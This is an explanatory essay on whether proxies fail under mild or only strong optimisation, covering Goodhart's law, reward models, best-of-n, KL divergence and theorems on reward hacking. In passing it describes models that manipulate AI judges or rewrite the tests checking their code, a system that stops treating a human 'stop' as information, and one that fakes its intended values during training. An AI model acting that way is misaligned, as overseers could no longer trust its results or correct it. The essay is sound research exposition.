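# Does every proxy fail under optimisation, or only under strong optimisation?

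## Proxies, true goals and how optimisation pressure is measured

In AI research, a proxy is a measurable quantity that developers optimise a system for because they cannot directly measure what they want, which is called the true goal. The two usually agree at first because people choose proxies that match the goal. Researchers disagree about what happens as optimisation continues. Some think any proxy stops serving its goal if a system pushes it hard enough, while others think proxies stay reliable under mild optimisation and break only at extremes. The answer matters for how developers train language models. It would also matter if someone told an AI system to minimise conflict, because conflict includes objections and disagreements that people have reason to keep.

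Schools use test scores as a proxy for pupils' knowledge because nobody can observe that knowledge directly. According to an interview from the University of Bonn (2023), students or teachers may find ways to raise scores without raising knowledge, and the scores then stop measuring what pupils know. The extent of this problem plausibly depends on how much effort goes into raising scores. A pupil who revises for a week probably learns some of the subject, but one who memorises past papers for a year may learn mainly the answers to those papers.

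### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. As Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (a definition of the money supply) that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, apparently most severely for the aggregates chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is put on it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, identifies his paper as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart himself calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited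 observation and no deeper analysis.

Most people now know Goodhart's law through the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that this version claims much more than Goodhart did. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. This shows that turning a measure into a target is not enough to spoil it; the measure must also differ from the goal. The example does not refute the view that all proxies fail, because temperature is what the thermostat's owner wants to control, not a proxy for it.

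### Reward models

In language-model training the usual proxy is a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score. To build one, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard method, which fits the scores to these choices with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

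P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as likely as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary.

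A reward model may predict people's choices badly, and those choices may not reflect what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Their experiments replace the human judges with a fixed, larger model, so they measure only errors in predicting the judgements, not errors in the judgements themselves.

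Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model, or use an automatic check such as a unit test for code. Automatic checks are narrow, although they look safer. Wang and colleagues point out that a check of only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. It builds on Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four using examples about height and basketball.

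Regressional failure occurs because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error in the proxy. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in Garrabrant's example stands only 6 ft 3 in, and a random seven-footer would probably play worse. The simplest model sets the proxy equal to the true value plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions with the same variance, an output that scores four points above average on the proxy will on average have a true value only two points above. True value keeps rising, at half the rate that the proxy suggests. (Where large errors are common enough, it can fall instead, as *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows.)

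In extremal failure, very high proxy values occur only in conditions unlike those in which people observed the correlation. Height predicts basketball ability, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 ft 11 in, needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also pictures all possible outcomes as a cloud of points centred on zero, with the proxy on one axis and the true value on the other. The two correlate, but no outcome outside a large circle around zero is possible. If someone draws outcomes at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value, the chosen outcome at first improves on both axes as the number of draws grows. With enough draws, it reaches the point on the circle where the proxy is highest, and there the true value is zero, no better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says regressional and extremal failure differ in the way that interpolation and extrapolation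 do. It adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to grow taller might take up basketball after noticing that basketball players are tall. Garrabrant tests for this kind of failure by checking whether it disappears when one selects cases where the proxy is already high instead of intervening to raise it.

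Adversarial failure requires a second agent with different aims who exploits someone's reliance on the proxy. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, which concerned people and banks that could respond to policy.

Gao and colleagues apply the same scheme to reward models, and use answer length to illustrate two of the four kinds of failure. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps, which is extremal failure. Informative answers may also just happen to be long. The reward model may then treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting for length adds words without adding information. They class this as causal failure, though they expect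 it to look much like regressional failure in their experiments. In 2022 they thought their models were too weak to attempt adversarial failure, but the survey by Wang and colleagues, four years later, includes models that manipulate an AI judge or rewrite the tests meant to check their code.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to grouping regressional failure with the other three kinds, because it does not feel like what the original law was about and any natural definition that included it would be very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that regressional failure is unavoidable for any inexact measure, so if it counts, the claim that every proxy fails is close to true by definition. But Garrabrant also calls it the most benign of the four, because someone who faces only this kind should still choose the option with the highest proxy value.

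### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

To claim that proxies fail only under strong optimisation, one needs a way to measure how strong the optimisation is. The usual approach compares a model's policy before and after optimisation. In this field, a policy assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. The base policy is the policy before any optimisation against the proxy. Gao and colleagues, for example, started from GPT-3 language models that they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations.

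Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle then repeats, each time from the policy that the previous step produced. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base policy, so that training maximises

average reward-model score − β × (KL divergence from the base policy)

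where β sets the weight of the penalty.

Best-of-n does not change the policy's parameters. The system draws n responses from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that best-of-n improves the average reward. The reward in that proof is the score used to select the response, so when a reward model supplies the score, the guarantee covers the proxy and not the true goal.

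### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the base policy. For an optimised policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: draw responses from the optimised policy, take for each the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and average the results. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. A policy that never gives half of the base policy's responses (counted by probability), and keeps the rest in their old proportions, makes each remaining response twice as likely, which comes to log 2, or 0.69 nats.

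For best-of-n, the standard value of the KL divergence from the base policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation gives each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of base-policy responses that score below it. Under the base policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Best-of-n selects a response of rank u only if the other n − 1 draws all rank lower, so it multiplies that response's probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u over these responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

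| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The largest value comes from Gao and colleagues' biggest best-of-n experiment. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 takes sixty times as much work but adds only about four nats.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie and that there are always better ones to find. When these assumptions fail, the formula gives only an upper bound, which is sometimes very loose. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the exact KL divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. This happens when the base policy has two equally likely responses, because once best-of-n almost always returns the better one, further draws change almost nothing. At n =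 4 the exact value is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 1,000 the exact value is 0.69 and the formula gives 5.9.

### Why equal KL divergence need not mean equal pressure

Even an exact KL divergence measures optimisation pressure imperfectly, because it counts every change in the policy, including changes unrelated to the reward. Suppose a base policy uses British spelling in 1% of its responses, and training makes it always do so but changes nothing else. Each response with British spelling becomes 100 times more likely, so the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If spelling doesn't affect the reward model's score, the proxy score stays the same. Choosing the response with the highest proxy score from about 270 samples also gives a KL divergence of about 4.6 nats, but all of that divergence comes from selecting for a higher proxy score.

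A change that is small in KL divergence can also matter a great deal. Suppose the base policy gives one response once in a million times and the optimised policy gives it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, far less than for best-of-4. Yet if the reward model scores that response absurdly high, or if the response does serious damage, this change may outweigh all the other effects of the optimisation.

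In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it. They explain that best-of-n searches close to the base policy, so its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last and, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They found KL divergence a good guide to optimisation pressure within a single method, where the trends were clean and repeatable, but they advise against using it to compare methods.

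The proxy score itself can also serve as a gauge, and on that measure reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike. But each reward model has its own scale, so researchers must recalibrate the scores before comparing reward models. No single number therefore marks where mild optimisation ends and strong optimisation begins. A developer who found best-of-n harmless up to six nats would still know little about whether reinforcement learning is harmless at six nats.

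## What each view claims, and when the two are compatible

The strongest form of the view that every proxy fails is that, if a proxy differs from the true goal, optimising it beyond some point reduces true value. Opponents expect this only under extreme optimisation pressure. The writers usually cited for these views make narrower claims and agree on some points.

### Yudkowsky on Goodhart's Curse and fragile value

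Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, coined the term "Goodhart's Curse". Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work, describes it as Goodhart's law combined with the optimiser's curse from decision analysis. The optimiser's curse is that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high, even if the estimates are unbiased, because an upward error makes an option more likely to be picked.

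Options with very uncertain estimates benefit most from this. In the entry's example, five options are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the highest estimate will probably choose one of the bad five. If the errors are normal and independent, the probability of this is about 90%, and the average outcome is a loss of $17. Picking at random would lose only $5 on average.

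An AI system that searches for actions with a high proxy score faces the same problem. A more powerful system searches more options and can find smaller and rarer errors, so according to the entry, the curse should get worse as systems become more powerful.

The entry also applies this argument to some proposed repairs. Suppose developers tell a system that human values are whatever human brains most want, and let it learn the details. At first the system is unsure what that means, so it takes people's objections as evidence. Once it has studied brains closely enough, it is no longer unsure, but the definition is still wrong. It may conclude that it should give everyone heroin, and it then has no reason to treat a shout of "stop" as new information.

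This is not a claim that every proxy fails. The entry says that powerful optimisation is "strongly liable" to magnify errors, but that nobody has yet written out the exact conditions for this convincingly. It also suggests research into mild optimisation, which would make little sense if proxies failed at every level of pressure.

In a 2009 essay Yudkowsky also argued that human value is fragile. He thinks that if the values that shape the future lack one important component, that future could be worth almost nothing. If they lacked a dislike of boredom, for example, the best possible future by that standard might be one perfect moment repeated for ever. He says that more than one component matters this much, but not that all of them do. The fragility argument concerns how much value would be lost through a proxy's errors, while Goodhart's Curse concerns whether a search will find those errors.

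### Grace and Turner

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would threaten humanity's existence. She says that someone may be able to fill these gaps, and does not claim that they prove the argument wrong. One gap is that Yudkowsky's examples of the fragility of value remove a whole component of value, which she says shows little about smaller errors. Human faces would count as fragile by the same reasoning, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but AI models that generate faces rarely leave out the nose. She expects a system that learns values from plenty of data to make similarly small errors.

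Grace adds that people's values differ, and that one person might reach different values depending on how they reflected. Putting an AI system with values in that range in charge might be no worse than putting another human in charge. The question is then whether developers can get close enough, and she says nobody knows how close that is. She makes an exception for a system that pretends during training to have the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply point by point that existing work already answers her objections, or that a slight change to the original argument removes them.

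In one case it is easy to say how close is close enough. Suppose the proxy score is never more than ε away from true value, for any output that the system could produce. Let x be the output with the highest proxy score and y the output with the highest true value. Then

true value of x ≥ proxy score of x − ε ≥ proxy score of y − ε ≥ true value of y − 2ε

The middle step holds because no output has a higher proxy score than x. The system ends up within 2ε of the best possible result, however hard it optimises. This supports Grace, but only if the error is small everywhere the search can reach. A developer usually knows the average error on ordinary outputs, which is a much weaker guarantee. The face example has the same limitation. A face generator produces samples that resemble its training photographs, and nobody has searched all possible images for the one a fixed face detector scores highest.

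Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". By robust grading he means a scoring procedure that gives the highest marks only to plans that are actually good. He agrees that an agent devoted to finding the highest-scoring plan would look for errors in the scoring, and he doubts that anyone can remove them all. He proposes training agents that do not choose plans by searching for the highest score.

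Turner compares two children, one who cares only about doing what his mother would rate as hard work and one who cares about working hard. They behave alike while they are young. As the first child becomes cleverer, he finds ways to earn high ratings without the work, whereas the second has no reason to look for such ways. The comparison supports Turner's distinction, but it does not show that training can reliably produce the second child. Developers cannot directly observe what an agent values, so they reward behaviour that looks right, and training therefore still optimises a proxy.

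Turner also thinks the optimiser's curse comes in degrees. A researcher in a bad mood who is choosing among three projects may misjudge one and pick a worse one, but the mistake is unlikely to be disastrous. A search through every possible plan is much more likely to reach one that the scoring procedure wildly overrates. This is close to the view that proxies work under mild optimisation, and Yudkowsky's argument does not contradict it.

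### Shortfall, plateau, reversal and net harm

The word "fail" covers several outcomes. As optimisation pressure increases, proxy divergence can take four forms:

- Shortfall: true value still rises, but by less than the proxy suggests.
- Plateau: more pressure no longer raises true value.
- Reversal: more pressure lowers true value. The turning point is the pressure at which true value peaks before it falls.
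- Net harm: true value has fallen below the base policy's level.

Writers do not always distinguish a plateau from a reversal. Manheim and Garrabrant, for instance, describe overoptimisation as the use of a metric to the point where further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which covers both. The difference matters to a developer because extra optimisation wastes computing power on a plateau but makes the system worse after a reversal.

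In a large group, the person who scores highest on a proxy is rarely the one who scores highest on the goal, even when the two correlate strongly. This pattern, known as "the tails come apart", is a form of regressional failure and a case of shortfall without reversal. Suppose the proxy and the goal both follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8, and someone selects the person with the highest proxy score. In a group of 1,000, that person's true value is on average 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the best person's is 3.2. In a group of a million, the figures are 3.9 and 4.9. The gap grows from about 0.6 to 1.0, but the selected person is also better than before. Whether the proxy seems to be getting worse or working well therefore depends on whether the selected person is compared with the best person available or an average one.

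The philosopher Sven Neth makes a similar distinction between standards of comparison. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), says that proxy failure happens, roughly, when maximising the proxy eventually makes true utility go down. He then defines two losses:

ideal proxy loss = best achievable true value − true value where the proxy is highest

actual proxy loss = true value at the start − true value where the proxy is highest

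A positive actual loss is net harm. The ideal loss can be positive even when optimisation has improved matters.

In Neth's example, true value is the sum of happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the proxy measures only happiness. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y be no more than 20. The best possible result is about 3.3 of each, a total of 6.6. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is a small improvement for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4, but a clear loss for someone who started with 3 of each, a total of 6.

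True value can rise before it falls. Suppose the optimiser leaves beauty alone until the limit on resources forces it to give some up. Starting from 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25, which is a reversal without net harm. Starting from 3 of each, it rises from 6 to about 6.6 and then falls to the same 4.25, well below where it began. In both cases, "the proxy works under mild pressure" and "the proxy fails in the limit" are true, because the first describes what happens before true value peaks and the second describes what happens after. Neth says his conclusions concern the long run and are compatible with short-run gains.

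### A proxy that fails, and a slightly better one that does not

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans imagines a base policy with three possible outputs, called A, B and C here. Each has a true value, which is the probability that the output is acceptable, and a spurious score for some feature that people favour in their recorded preferences but that does not make an output acceptable. The proxy is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of 0.6 on true value. The last column shows the proxy scores for a weight of 0.7.

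| Output | Base probability | True value | Spurious score | Proxy score (weight 0.6) | Proxy score (weight 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

With a weight of 0.6, the proxy looks good on ordinary outputs. Its correlation with true value under the base policy is 0.88, and it correctly scores A above B, which together make up 98% of what the base policy produces. But it gives the highest score to C, the worst of the three outputs. Gans shows that in reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty, expected true value ends at 0.4 as the weight on the penalty shrinks towards zero, compared with 0.743 under the base policy.

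Gans does not apply best-of-n to this example. The best-of-n figures below are a separate calculation from his numbers. Best-of-n returns C whenever at least one of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. It returns B only if every draw is B, which has probability 0.49^n. In all other cases it returns A. Expected true value is therefore

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^n − 0.3 × 0.49^n

The last term is the loss from having to return B, and it almost vanishes within a few draws. The middle term shrinks more slowly, as C becomes more likely to turn up.

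| n | Expected proxy score (weight 0.6) | Expected true value (weight 0.6) | Expected true value (weight 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 | 0.900 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 | 0.900 |

With the original weight, the turning point comes at n = 4 and net harm begins at n = 19. True value tends to 0.4 as n grows. The proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would see nothing wrong. The exact KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.5 nats at the turning point and 1.1 nats where net harm begins.

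The results also depend on the optimisation method. A similar calculation for reinforcement learning with the penalty gives a higher peak than best-of-n, about 0.862, when the penalty weight β is around 0.035. Net harm begins when β drops below about 0.008.

Raising the weight on true value from 0.6 to 0.7 removes the turning point altogether. A now has the highest proxy score, and expected true value under best-of-n becomes

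0.9 − 0.5 × 0.51^n + 0.2 × 0.49^n

This increases with every extra draw and approaches 0.9, the best value available. The new proxy still scores C above B, although B is the better output, so an imperfect proxy need not fail, even under unlimited optimisation. In the limit, only the output with the highest proxy score matters here, and A overtakes C once the weight passes 8/13, or about 0.615.

The example partly supports both views. A small improvement in the proxy eliminated harm that was certain in the limit, which fits Grace's point that closeness is a matter of degree. But a test on ordinary outputs would barely have shown the difference, since the correlation was already 0.88 and rose only to 0.96. The general error bound doesn't settle the question either. With the original weight, the largest gap between proxy score and true value is 0.28, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.56,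 and the actual loss against the best output is 0.5. With the new weight, the bound still allows a loss of up to 0.42, but the actual loss is zero.

### What remains in dispute

Taken literally, the claim that every imperfect proxy has a turning point is false. The normal distributions and the improved version of Gans's proxy are counterexamples. A defender could reply that a language model has far more than three possible outputs, and that at least one of them is almost certainly like C. The impossibility theorems support a version of this reply for systems with limited resources, while under the tail theorems the answer depends on how common very large errors are. Neither the reply nor the counterexamples establish what happens with a particular reward model.

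When a turning point exists, its location may matter more than its existence. Suppose C appears once in a million outputs instead of once in fifty, and A and B share the rest equally. With the original proxy, true value reaches 0.900 by about ten draws and is still about 0.895 at 10,000. Net harm begins at about 357,000 draws. True value still tends to 0.4 in the limit, as before, but a developer who needs only ten draws could use this proxy with a wide margin of safety. In Gans's version, the margin runs from four draws to eighteen. Developers need to know how much pressure brings most of the benefit, and how much more brings harm.

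Grace gives an economic reason to expect useful systems to stop short of harmful optimisation. If systems that pursue their stated objective as hard as possible tend to cause damage, buyers will prefer systems that pursue it less hard. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She concedes that buyers would still go further than is good for society, because other people bear part of the damage. Her argument also assumes that buyers notice the damage. In Gans's example, they would have to measure true value separately, and people usually adopt a proxy because they can't do that easily. Neth also describes knowing when a proxy is failing as a difficult problem in general, and he expects optimisation pressure on AI systems to rise if developers keep using more computing power to train them.

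The two sides also expect different amounts of damage beyond the turning point. In Gans's example, true value cannot fall below 0.4, because the base policy can produce nothing worse. Neth's example has a similar floor, since beauty cannot fall below zero. For an AI system in use, the floor depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that over-optimises a reward model may write worse answers, but a system that controls money or machinery can cause worse outcomes. Yudkowsky has in mind a system powerful enough to determine the whole future, and he thinks there may be almost no floor for such a system. Grace replies that a future under slightly wrong AI values should be compared with a future under other people's values, which would not match one's own exactly either.

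## Arguments that a fixed proxy must eventually fail

Gans's improved proxy never fails, but it has only three outputs to rank. Several researchers argue that a proxy for a complex goal in a complex world must eventually fail. One argument concerns things people value that the proxy leaves out, another the policies it ranks in the wrong order, and a third how much information a safe proxy must contain. All three rest on proved theorems, but critics can still dispute whether the premises hold for real AI systems and whether the conclusions amount to failure.

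### Omitted goods that compete for resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) generalise Neth's example, in which maximising happiness used up the resources for beauty. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value. True value rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and a robot keeps changing the world to push the proxy score towards its maximum.

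Suppose, for example, that people value two goods, in amounts a and b, and that true value is ln a + ln b, so an extra unit of a good matters more when there is less of it. The proxy is a alone. The two goods share a budget of 10 units, and the robot starts with 2 of each, which leaves 6 units unspent.

| a (the proxy) | b | True value | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | start |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | turning point |
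| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | |
| 9.6 | 0.4 | 1.35 | net harm |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | |

At first the robot uses the spare budget to increase a without reducing b. Once it reaches 8 units of a, it can increase a further only by reducing b. Net harm begins when b drops below about 0.42. After that, the proxy score can rise by less than half a unit, while true value falls without limit as b approaches zero. The best possible result, 5 units of each, has a true value of 3.22.

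Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens to every incomplete proxy under four conditions:

- True value and the proxy are continuous, and each rises whenever one of the attributes it depends on rises.
- The resource constraint is continuous and tightens whenever any attribute rises, so that cutting any attribute makes room for more of any other.
- Among the possible states that reach a given level of true value, no attribute can rise or fall without limit. (In mathematical terms, this set of states is compact.) Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
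- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, fully optimising the proxy drives true value down to any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whichever route the robot takes. The two-good example meets the conditions if we measure each good by its logarithm.

The proof starts with the highest proxy score the robot can reach without letting true value fall below an arbitrary level. From that state, the robot can still raise its score by cutting an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources for a rewarded one. At any higher score, true value is below the chosen level, so a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually push true value below that level.

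The condition that all attributes compete is the easiest to challenge. Suppose the two goods have separate budgets of 5 units each. The robot raises a from 2 to 5, and true value rises from 1.39 to 2.30 and stays there. The robot would gain nothing by cutting b, although the proxy is as incomplete as before. The condition also excludes cases where one good supports another. If a factory's output depends on its workers' health, a robot that maximises long-run output has a reason to protect their health, even if its proxy doesn't include it. A defender of the condition can reply that many goods draw on the same money, energy and human attention, and that a more capable system will find more ways to turn one good into another.

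It is also a strong assumption that the proxy completely omits something of value. A reward model trained on people's overall judgements may respond, at least weakly, to everything the judges noticed. In the example, a small weight on b is enough to prevent net harm. If the proxy is ln a + 0.05 ln b, the robot stops at about 9.5 units of a and 0.5 of b, where true value is 1.51. This is far from the best result but better than the start. But the form of the proxy matters as much as the weight. With a proxy of a + 0.9b, the robot would still reduce b to zero, because a unit of a always scores more than a unit of b.

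Wang and colleagues propose an informal version of the omission argument, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. They argue that a simple score has to give the same value to many different behaviours, and that strong optimisation pushes the policy into regions where the score stays high but true value drops. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) objects that compression alone does not make this inevitable, because a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task needs. According to *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), Wang and Huang prove a weaker result formally, that an agent will under-invest in any dimension of quality its evaluation omits. This guarantees a worse outcome than the best possible one, but it does not guarantee a reversal.

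The size of the loss depends on the other two conditions. If a law kept b at 1 unit or more, the robot would stop at 9 units of a, with a true value of 2.20, which is a reversal without net harm. If true value were a + b instead of the sum of logarithms, moving units from b to a would not change it, because neither good would become more valuable as it became scarcer.

The unlimited loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not occur in their own illustration, a content recommender whose true value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. True value rises at first, then levels off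 and falls. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the others are zero, a total of 14.1. Optimising the proxy does not push diversity or well-being below zero, because the square of a negative number is positive, so negative values would use up attention instead of freeing it. The recommender may well still end up worse than it began.

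Finally, the theorem assumes that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to the model can prevent the loss. If the robot must leave omitted attributes unchanged, and the proxy agrees with true value while they stay fixed, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true value. In the example, the robot would stop at the turning point. Alternatively, people can update the proxy as circumstances change. With 8 units of a and 2 of b, an extra unit of b is worth about four times as much as an extra unit of a, so a person would now reward b. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can reach the best possible state by combining the two methods.

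Updating the proxy requires a robot that does not waste resources, for example by destroying a large amount of b to gain a trace of a. If it might do that, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must let them change its proxy. The theorem therefore applies to a proxy that people leave in place indefinitely, and it gives no estimate of how long they can safely do so.

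### Pairs of policies that a proxy ranks wrongly

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a stronger safety condition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable with respect to a true goal if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true value. If no such switch exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their main theorem concerns stochastic policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities, as language models normally do when they sample text. If every stochastic policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the true goal gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, but it assumes nothing about how actions affect the environment.

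The standard is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a system can produce three outputs, A, B and C, and the proxy ranks them correctly but scores B slightly too low, with no other errors.

| Output | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A policy that always gives B has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.5. A policy that gives A 30% of the time and C the other 70% has 0.55 for both. The mixture has the higher proxy score and the lower true value, so this proxy is hackable.

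Expected reward is an average of the rewards for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action. As the weights shift in a given direction, the average changes at a constant rate. If two rewards rank policies differently, shifting the weights in some direction raises one average and lowers the other. When all the probabilities are free to vary, a small step in that direction is always possible.

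Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that a competent training method will not stop at bad ones, or only policies that are almost deterministic. In the three-output example, one policy could give B 1% of the time and another could give C 0.7% of the time, with both giving A otherwise. The second has the higher proxy score (0.8965 against 0.896) but the lower true value (0.8965 against 0.897). Choosing it over the first would lose only 0.0005 of true value, but the definition treats this error in the same way as a catastrophic one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work could ignore reversals below some minimum size, or count how many pairs a proxy misranks.

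More basically, the theorem proves only that a bad pair exists. Concluding that the proxy will fail also requires showing that optimisation is likely to move from the better policy in some pair to the worse one. In the three-output example, the proxy is hackable, but neither of the usual methods makes such a move. The proxy ranks the outputs correctly, so best-of-n replaces an output only with a truly better one, and true value never falls as n grows. Reinforcement learning with a KL divergence penalty likewise shifts probability from worse outputs to better ones as the penalty weakens.

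Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path optimisation takes. They argue that reinforcement learning is poorly understood, often fails to reach the optimum, and can suddenly jump to a new kind of behaviour. A guarantee that holds for every path would therefore be valuable. But they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized", which follows only if "safely" means with a guarantee against hacking on every possible path.

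They also accept that some bad pairs matter less than others. A complicated behaviour with high true value and a low proxy score does little harm, because optimisation is unlikely to find it and then abandon it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. Simple behaviours with the same mismatch are more worrying, because they may appear early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy before further optimisation removes them.

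The conclusion also depends on which policies are available. If the set is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal and isn't constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to rule out a degenerate case where all the policies lie along a single line. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom gives an unhackable proxy, but rewarding it only for the attic gives a hackable one, because cleaning the attic alone then scores more than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although it is worth less to the owner.

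If the robot can also act randomly, such as by cleaning the attic half the time, the reward for attic and bedroom misranks a pair of policies too. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and has a true value of 1. But the robot doesn't have to choose between rooms. It can clean all three and still get the highest possible proxy score, so this is also a case of goods without a shared budget.

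*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement of unhackability "clearly too restrictive". The same definition is more useful when applied to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares only two, a reference policy and the policy that maximises the proxy. A proxy is then hackable only if maximising it leaves true value below the reference policy's level, which means that unlimited optimisation does net harm. The three-output proxy is not hackable in this sense because A is best on both measures.

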